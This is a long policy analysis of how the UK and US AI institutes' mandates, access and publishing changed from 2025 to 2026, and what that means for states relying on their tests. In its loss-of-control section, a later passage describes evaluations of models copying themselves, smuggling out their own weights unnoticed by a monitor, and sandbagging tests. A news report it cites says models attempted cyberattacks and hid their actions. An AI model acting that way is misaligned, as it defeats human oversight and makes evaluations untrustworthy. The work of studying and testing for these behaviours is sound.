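# The 2025 mandate changes at the UK and US AI institutes and what they mean for states that rely on them

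## What are the UK and US AI institutes, and what does it mean to rely on them?

The British and American governments each run a small technical body that tests the most capable AI models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, or AISI (the UK institute), which ministers founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The American body (the US centre) is part of the Department of Commerce. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Both bodies produce evidence about what AI models can do and how well the models' safeguards hold, but neither is a regulator. Other governments also rely on this evidence.

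### Frontier models and how the institutes test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it two years later. Only a handful of companies build such models, and the leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as helping with a cyberattack. In the simplest kind, testers ask the model questions and mark its answers against a key. In an agent-based evaluation, they give the model software tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and let it work through many steps alone. In a safeguard evaluation, they ask for things the developer has trained the model to refuse and count how often the model provides them.

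This is called pre-deployment testing when an outside body does it before the developer releases the model. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way in autumn 2024, and the case shows the usual order of events.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US centre, which is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the centre a way to receive major new models before and after their public release. The centre also planned to work with the UK institute to send the companies suggestions for making their models safer.

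Anthropic then gave both institutes access to the new model before its launch, and their staff ran the tests. Marking free-form answers by hand is slow, so for the American work on safeguards, for example, the testers built a "judge", a second language model with written instructions for grading the first one's replies. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how they developed the judge, and printed its instructions in an appendix, where other testers could copy or criticise them.

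Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October. On 19 November, the institutes published a long technical report and a short overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which summarises the findings in each domain. A government that waited for publication therefore learned the results four weeks after the model's launch. The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 that December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, and the UK team followed its software results with a section on what future tests could add.

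No official approved a release at any point in this sequence. British ministers had ruled that out at the start, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which stated that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. They defined an evaluation as a way to improve understanding of a system, not as a pass/fail test, and left others to decide what to do about the system.

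### Two bodies without a statute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, during the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the chair of a House of Lords committee that the Taskforce was becoming a permanent body, and attached a paper on its functions (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Parliament's role in the founding was to receive this notice. The institute took over the Taskforce's staff and chair, and the government promised to match its 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could keep showing that it needed the money.

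Its first mandate (the set of risks and tasks that a government assigns to such a body) was wide. The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the department gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. For the evaluations it listed four priorities:

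1. dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons;
2. societal impacts, among them manipulation, biased outputs, privacy harms and damage to democracy;
3. the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily an attacker can get round their safeguards;
4. loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

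The same paper defined "AI safety" broadly enough to cover all of this. The definition included deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. The paper defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems against attack, theft and leaks. Both were within the institute's scope from the first day. By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute had reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing.

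The US announced its institute in the same week as the UK. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) states that the department was acting at President Biden's direction, to carry out duties that his executive order on AI had given it a few days before. The institute's first tasks resembled the work of NIST, which has worked on measurement and standards for more than 120 years. It was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. It was also to align its work with that of similar institutes in allied countries, especially the British one. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director early in 2024.

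FedScoop reported in June 2026 that Congress had never put the US centre into law. A bill to do so, the AI Security and Innovation Act, reached the House of Representatives that month. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), records that the House science committee advanced it on 25 June. Representative Jay Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

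A president or prime minister can rename, redirect or relocate a body that a predecessor set up by executive decision. In July 2026, the UK Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the UK institute since its founding, and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records the move in one line of a long list. If a statute established either institute, a later government could undo that only through a vote of the legislature.

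The UK institute is much larger than the US centre, even though the AI industry is concentrated in the US. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the ratio closer to one to six because it counts about $15 million for the US centre, including half of a two-year loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff.

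### Access by consent

Neither institute can require companies to share their models. The British founders acknowledged that their evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". They had only a pledge of priority access that the leading companies had given to the Taskforce, and they hoped to extend it. Three years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reported that the institute still relied on companies' goodwill and that only legislation could give it the power to compel them to share models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called the American memoranda "non-legally binding", and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre's staff.

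The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing. The US traffic safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. AI developers, however, can choose whether to hand over their models, and the test results don't lead to standards.

The institutes need developers' consent most when they test models before release. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it to some extent, and the UK institute's first published results, in May 2024, came from models already open to the public. But a developer has less room to fix a model quietly after release. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since they get free work from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons and cyber operations that no company is allowed to know. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment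 tests. These benefits make voluntary testing more dependable than it sounds, as long as the companies' interests align with their home government's wishes.

### What reliance means

A relying state uses another country's evaluations instead of, or in addition to, its own. This is attractive because testing a frontier model takes scarce staff, a lot of computing power, sometimes secret knowledge, and a developer willing to give access. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten other countries have set up bodies like the UK institute, but few governments could match it on all of these.

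States rely on the institutes in several ways, with different risks. The lightest form of reliance is reading what the institutes publish. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models then exceeded even that pace. The institute has also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the closed models of four to seven months earlier. A ministry with no testers of its own can use this published gap to estimate how long it has between the first appearance of a dangerous skill and the point when any criminal can run a model that has it.

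The institutes share other findings in confidence. The British institute's founding paper promised to share results with other countries where developers would deploy the models, as far as this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately", and the two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model tests. A state that receives such findings learns more than the public does, and perhaps sooner, but it depends on the sender's view of what is appropriate to share.

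A government can use the institutes' tools and methods without relying on their findings. In 2024 the UK institute made its testing platform, Inspect, open source, and several other national institutes now run their own evaluations on it. This form of reliance leaves a state the most independent, because its copy of the code will keep working whatever the UK institute does. But to test a model before its release, the state still needs an agreement with the developer.

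The heaviest form of reliance is to base a domestic decision on a foreign test. Suppose a health ministry lets its hospitals use a new model because the UK institute tested it and reported nothing alarming. The ministry is using the test as assurance, meaning evidence on which a government bases its confidence that an AI system is safe enough to allow or use. An evaluation can be part of that evidence. But the UK institute's founders declined in advance to certify anything as safe, and its testers did not assess whether the model suits a hospital. The judgment that the model is safe enough for hospitals is therefore the ministry's own.

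### What a relying state needs

Five things determine whether any kind of reliance is reasonable: whether the institute covers the right risks, has access to models, produces sound results, discloses them, and can be expected to continue its work. An institute can fail on any of these even if it does well on others. For example, one with excellent access and careful methods is of little use to other states if it doesn't share its results.

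An institute's mandate determines what it tests, and the other states that rely on it have no vote on that mandate. A country worried about election manipulation, or about models that treat its minorities unfairly, could find both concerns on the British list of 2023. The home government can narrow the list without consulting the countries that were counting on the items it removes. If a report then leaves out bias, those countries can't easily tell whether the testers found none or didn't look for it.

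A relying state also depends on the access the institute has negotiated. It is not a party to the memoranda, so it has nobody to complain to if a developer or the developer's own government cuts off that access.

Soundness is harder to judge from outside. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability or weak safeguards is fairly robust, because if testers got a model to break into a network, the model can do it. But a clean result may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. The founding paper acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate a system's capabilities and that evaluations may be unable to "assure that safeguards are effective". Outsiders can judge soundness better when methods are published in full, as the judge's instructions were in 2024, and when a second team is involved, so the joint tests were more useful to them than either institute's work alone.

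Disclosure means that the findings reach the relying state early enough and in enough detail to act on. Developers publish some findings in the safety documents that accompany their models. Transformer reported that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. A foreign government cannot tell from these documents whether the US centre found nothing new or found vulnerabilities that nobody published.

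Continuity is the easiest need to forget while everything works. The doubling estimates are meaningful only because the same institute measured the same kind of skill for long enough to see a trend. A government that relies on a friendly country's testing team instead of building its own cannot assemble one in the weeks between a policy change there and the next model release.

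## What did the US and the UK decline to sign in Paris in February 2025?

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. About 60 governments signed its closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. States that relied on the two countries' AI institutes had to work out whether the US and UK governments were abandoning work they had started or had only declined to sign a statement.

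### What the signatories agreed to

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Statement's six short paragraphs in full, with a list of signatories. The signatories set themselves six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good outcomes for workers; sustainability; and more coordination in international governance. Most of the verbs create no obligations. The signatories "recognize" needs, "commend" earlier summits and "look forward" to later ones.

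Alongside the statement, nine countries, among them France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs. They promised to keep addressing AI's threat to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency, but they set no deadline and made no body responsible. A note at the top of the statement limits all of this to civil uses of AI (Digital Watch, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

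The Statement had no legal force. When officials in Brussels asked the member states to approve the EU's signature, they classed it as a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

Counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Canadian list has 58 states, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch's list omits Cambodia, includes Estonia twice and adds organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries. Late signatures may explain the gap. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French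 presidency had said more countries could still join. China and India signed, as did every G7 member except the US and the UK.

### The American delegation and its reasons

Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included Lynne Parker, principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sriram Krishnan, the office's senior adviser on AI. The administration had cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including the US AI Safety Institute's representatives, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The report appeared three days before the summit and relied on anonymous sources. Neither department had responded when it was published.

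The US declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that American objections to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" had become public before the summit ended. Readers can only infer the official reasons from Vance's speech, which did not mention the Statement.

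JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the US aimed to keep American AI the worldwide "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make it good for American workers. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned against partnership with authoritarian regimes, shortly before China signed the summit's statement.

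Vance argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rule would protect the public or the company. He ended by saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) also highlighted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

Much of this is compatible with the Statement, whose signatories also wanted innovation to thrive and worried about concentrated markets. The conflict was over the passages on sustainability, equality and international governance. A year later Michael Kratsios, the director of the same White House office, was more explicit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United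 States probably objected to the politics of the text, since it contained nothing about testing models.

### The British reasons

The British government's reasons were almost the reverse of the American ones. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much" of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

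Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the UK government's position almost word for word in answer to a question from the House of Lords. Twycross also pointed out that the UK had signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. So the UK had no general objection to sustainability, the word that reportedly troubled the US government.

The communities minister, Alex Norris, denied that the UK had sided with the new US administration, saying "that's not how we make decisions", in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*. City AM gives some reason to suspect that it had. On the Monday the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the UK was still negotiating with the French, and called the US an "unignorable force". On the Tuesday the Prime Minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the US position or the reasons for it. That is odd, because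 the press had already reported the US objections, but it doesn't show that the two governments coordinated.

The government's stated reasons for not signing were weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The government objected to omissions, but it could have signed the text and asked for a stronger one next time. Its complaint was accurate, though. The text was restricted to civil uses, which excluded military AI, as at earlier summits, but the drafters could still have discussed a criminal group using a model to attack a power grid. They left out that kind of risk, which is a large part of what the UK institute tests for.

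### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris on testing

Both countries had signed the texts of the two earlier summits, which offered more than the Paris statement to states that rely on their institutes. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluations. A smaller group went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outside bodies evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries, and in working with others on this.

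The same ten countries and the EU met again at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, they said they might exchange evaluations and information about models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the International Network), a group of government testing bodies, grew out of that statement and launched in November 2024.

| Text | UK and US | On testing models | On sharing results |
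|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both signed | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through evaluations | Encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure dangerous capabilities |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Both joined | Governments have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place | Governments collaborate on evaluations "as appropriate" |
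| Seoul statement of intent, May 2024 | Both signed | Governments may exchange evaluations or create them jointly | Governments may share information on models' capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Neither signed | Nothing | Nothing on test results; knowledge-sharing on energy and jobs only |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Both endorsed | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Nothing on test results |

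The Paris Statement contains no duty to test a model or share a result. It does not use the words "evaluation" or "institute", and it uses "audit" only once, in a list of things the public-interest platform might support. Its only link to the earlier work is a sentence that commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the public that the Statement "builds on" the two earlier declarations, which somewhat overstates the connection.

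The older texts did not create a duty either. In the Bletchley testing statement, which the UK government published, the important promises carry qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where possible", and no relying state could have used it to demand a test report. But a diplomat could at least cite it when asking for one. The Paris Statement contained no such wording, even for the countries that signed it. Those countries included every member of the Bletchley testing group except the US and the UK: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU.

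The shift away from safety at the Paris summit extended beyond the US and the UK. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) called the new emphasis on competition and growth a significant change for AI policy, which had focused on safety. President Emmanuel Macron closed the summit after Vance had left, saying that he too wanted to cut red tape but thought trustworthy AI needed some regulation, the German broadcaster DW reported.

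### New Delhi, a year later

India held the next summit in February 2026, and this time both the US and the UK endorsed the declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Again the counts vary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on the day of publication, and Fortune (2026) counted 88 endorsers.

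The declaration's wording helps to explain why Washington could accept it. The terms "sustainable", "inclusive", "governance" and "safety" never appear, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty. They also "take note" of several optional projects, of which the closest to testing is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries may use.

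The American delegation had changed too. It included William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, which Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) attributes to the US centre. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies, which is consistent with what Kratsios said that week.

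The British endorsement is harder to reconcile with the UK's 2025 position. The New Delhi text is no clearer than the Paris one on global governance, and it has nothing on national security beyond general remarks about the security of AI systems. If those gaps were enough to stop the UK from signing in Paris, they should have stopped it in New Delhi too. Either the government had lowered its standard or something else had influenced its decision in 2025. The obvious candidate is a wish not to stand apart from a new American administration, but this is a guess. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

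### Was the refusal a warning?

On the day the UK declined to sign, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact said the decision damaged the country's credibility (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might undercut any British claim to lead on trustworthy AI, or might be mostly rhetoric for markets and trade partners, since the government still intended to put binding rules on the most powerful models. The second reading now looks less plausible, because in 2026 the UK institute still relied on companies' goodwill.

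The refusal, however, meant very little for the institutes' services. The day after the summit, the US institute's memoranda with developers and the two institutes' agreement with each other still stood, and anyone could still download Inspect. None of these arrangements depended on a summit text, and signing this one would not have made any of them more secure.

The case for treating the refusal to sign as a warning depends on what came next. Within days, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and within four months the US converted its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The refusal did not cause either change, but the explanations the two governments gave in Paris hinted at the direction of both. The UK government said the text neglected security, while Vance spoke of opportunity and of American technology as the gold standard. This is easier to see in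 hindsight, but a ministry that had read the speeches as well as the list of signatories could have guessed that both mandates were about to change, and roughly how. It would not have learned whether the institutes would keep their access to models or go on publishing their results.

The US sent its vice president to the Paris summit but kept its own testers at home. Those cancelled trips were a better clue to how much it valued the testers' contacts abroad than its refusal to sign. The New Delhi summit also suggests that signatures are a poor guide, since both countries endorsed its declaration in the year in which the US centre stopped publishing its reports and the White House briefly asked developers to keep new models from British testers.

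## What changed when the UK institute became the AI Security Institute?

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. He explained the change to Parliament on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, and in a written statement that a colleague repeated in the House of Lords. The announcement, letter and statement are largely consistent about what Kyle was adding to the institute's work, but less so about whether he was removing anything.

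### Crime, defence scientists and foreign models

In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the Munich speech, ministers linked the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications". Their examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. This extended the mandate, because the priorities ministers set when they founded the institute in 2023 included cybercrime and weapons but not fraud or child abuse.

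The government also promised a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, though this may not have been new. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) used the present tense, writing that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory to assess what advanced models can do in areas of science with both peaceful and harmful uses. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community.

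Kyle's third change was to tell the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The founding paper already covered open-source systems, so this changed the institute's priorities more than its scope. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, then said that the UK had to scrutinise models from every jurisdiction. This was probably a polite reference to China. The institute did as Kyle asked, basing its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

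In both documents of 24 February, Kyle made clear that loss of control, the fourth of the 2023 priorities, was still on the list, although the Munich press release had mentioned only ways people might misuse AI. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the researcher Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the country must not ignore them.

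### Had the institute ever worked on bias?

Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change". The government said in the same press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the letter to Onwurah uses nearly the same words. But in the written statement, Kyle told Parliament that neither free speech nor decisions about "what counts as bias" were central to the team's work, and that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

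The press release and the letter are about the future, and a minister has little reason to rule something out unless somebody might otherwise do it. The written statement describes what was already the case. If it is accurate, the institute dropped no work on bias in February 2025, because it had never done any.

This is true of freedom of speech. It was not among the four evaluation priorities of 2023, so the institute lost nothing by excluding it. The exclusion may have been meant for an American audience, since Vice President Vance, in Paris that week, had attacked European rules on online content.

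Bias was part of the institute's work before the name change. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included both "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" on the institute's founding list, and suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. The institute also ran bias tests and published the results. In February 2024 it presented two of these tests as one of its first case studies (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

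In the first, its researchers repeated an academic study of image generators, using the same prompts on a larger and newer set of models. Image quality had improved, but the pictures still showed the same stereotypes.

The institute designed the second test itself. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and set up a language model to act as the teenager's friend, as some commercial apps do. Then they changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class, and recorded which career the model recommended. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy in 93% of its answers and a historian's career in 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because biased career advice could cost someone money.

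Kyle's claim of continuity has some basis, though. These studies were demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, not part of the routine testing of new models. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, its first published results on named risks, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and autonomy. Its joint tests with the Americans that autumn did not cover bias either. Even in February 2024, it planned to focus its societal work on psychological effects and what people come to believe. Bias had already become a minor part of the institute's published work by the time Kyle put it outside the institute's focus.

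Kyle told Onwurah that his department, which no longer exists, was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. As he described them, neither involves testing each new frontier model.

### The fear of a turn towards defence

Some critics worried more about the institute's new direction than about the work it was leaving behind. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the British government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She pointed out that the models have security weaknesses, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the prospect that the institute might study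 these dangers, but worried that it would instead do "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and declare military systems safe too early.

Kyle's three documents do not commit the institute to approving AI for the armed forces. He said the defence laboratory's role was to help assess what models can do in sensitive areas of science. The institute could hardly study biological weapons without people who know about them. On this point, Khlaaf was predicting a policy the government had not announced.

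Her argument that safety evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships" was stronger. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, under which the company would look at how its assistant Claude could improve public services. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, handled the agreement, but it was in the same department as the institute and answered to the same minister. Kyle was therefore responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for getting economic benefits from them. The July 2026 reorganisation moved the Sovereign AI unit to the new business department. This helps protect the institute's independence, though that was probably not the reason for the move.

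### The work since the renaming

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is the best guide to what the institute does under its new name. It sets out six areas of risk. Four clearly derive from the founding list of 2023, and the other two, criminal misuse and societal resilience, are mostly new.

| Risk | Founding priorities, 2023 | Kyle's documents, February 2025 | Research agenda after the renaming |
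|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Central | Two areas of their own |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cybercrime only | Added, with a new team | An area of its own |
| Loss of control | Listed | In the letter and statement, but not the press release | An area of its own |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Listed | Not mentioned | An area of its own |
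| Disruption of markets, jobs and infrastructure | Not listed | Infrastructure mentioned in passing | An area of its own, new in 2025 |
| Privacy harms | Listed | Not mentioned | No area of its own |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Outside the focus | No area of its own |

For its first method, the criminal misuse team worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for technical help with crimes. Some were openly criminal, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded the questions to make a large set, put them to a range of models, and had another model mark each reply as a substantial answer, an insubstantial answer or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the tests were limited because they used only text, allowed one question at a time, and measured whether a model would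 comply, not whether its help would be useful to a criminal.

The 2024 career test used much the same method of writing many versions of a prompt, collecting the replies and counting the results. An institute that can do one can do the other, so a lack of skill does not easily explain why bias is missing from the agenda.

Research on manipulation fared much better, even though Kyle's documents do not mention it. The institute's human influence team studies how models persuade and deceive people, and how users form one-sided emotional bonds with them. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a "detective" tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with that player, who may be lying. The institute has since published a large-scale experimental study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which checks, in five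 languages and in both speech and text, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

The same team also plans to study advice on health, relationships and careers. In 2024 the institute wanted to know whether a model gave a poorer teenager different advice from a richer one, and now it wants to know whether the advice leaves the user better or worse off. Both are good questions, but a model whose advice helps users on average could still advise poorer and richer teenagers differently.

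Work on loss of control has grown considerably. The institute built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. One task requires a model to smuggle out a copy of its own parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The agenda also covers "sandbagging" at length, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. It also compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology.

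A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported in April that the institute had judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than anything it had tested before. Eastern Eye reported that in other recent tests, models had tried to mount cyberattacks, invented false identities and hidden what they were doing, all without being told to. Later in the year, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which put the institute's early access in doubt.

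Adding a crime to the institute's mandate does not give it power to prevent that crime. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's work before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She was arguing for compulsory vetting of models.

### Staff and money

The institute grew throughout these changes. In February 2024, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year, up from 23. The institute had more than 30 by May. By autumn 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, which may be a slightly wider category than "researchers".

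The institute's budget is harder to trace between the initial £100 million in 2023 and the rough estimate of £80–90 million a year for 2026. After the renaming, the institute launched a fund for outside researchers working on topics such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. The fund had £5 million, enough for 25 maximum-size grants, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

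In November 2026 ministers announced a much larger sum, with the Budget adding £500 million for AI security to the £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But that money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the institute's share could be small.

The institute stopped working on bias because ministers decided it was not the institute's job, not because money was short. The institute more than quadrupled its technical staff, so it could have kept two or three people on the subject.

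### Closer to the Prime Minister

Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up the institute's parent department in July 2026, and accounts differed on where the institute would go. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* puts it in the Cabinet Office, as does the official list of changes. But Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Ruth Anderson, answering for the government in the Lords, said it would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office also hosts the AI Taskforce, which steers the government's overall AI strategy. In the autumn, the institute's website still named the abolished department.

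In the same Lords debate, the independent peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that a reorganisation of this kind takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models. One sign of strain came in September, when the chair of a parliamentary committee complained in a letter published by the UK Parliament that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee was finishing an inquiry into AI and the future of work, and the institute's own agenda includes threats to the labour market. One slow reply doesn't prove much about the reorganisation, but foreign governments have less leverage than an MP to get an answer.

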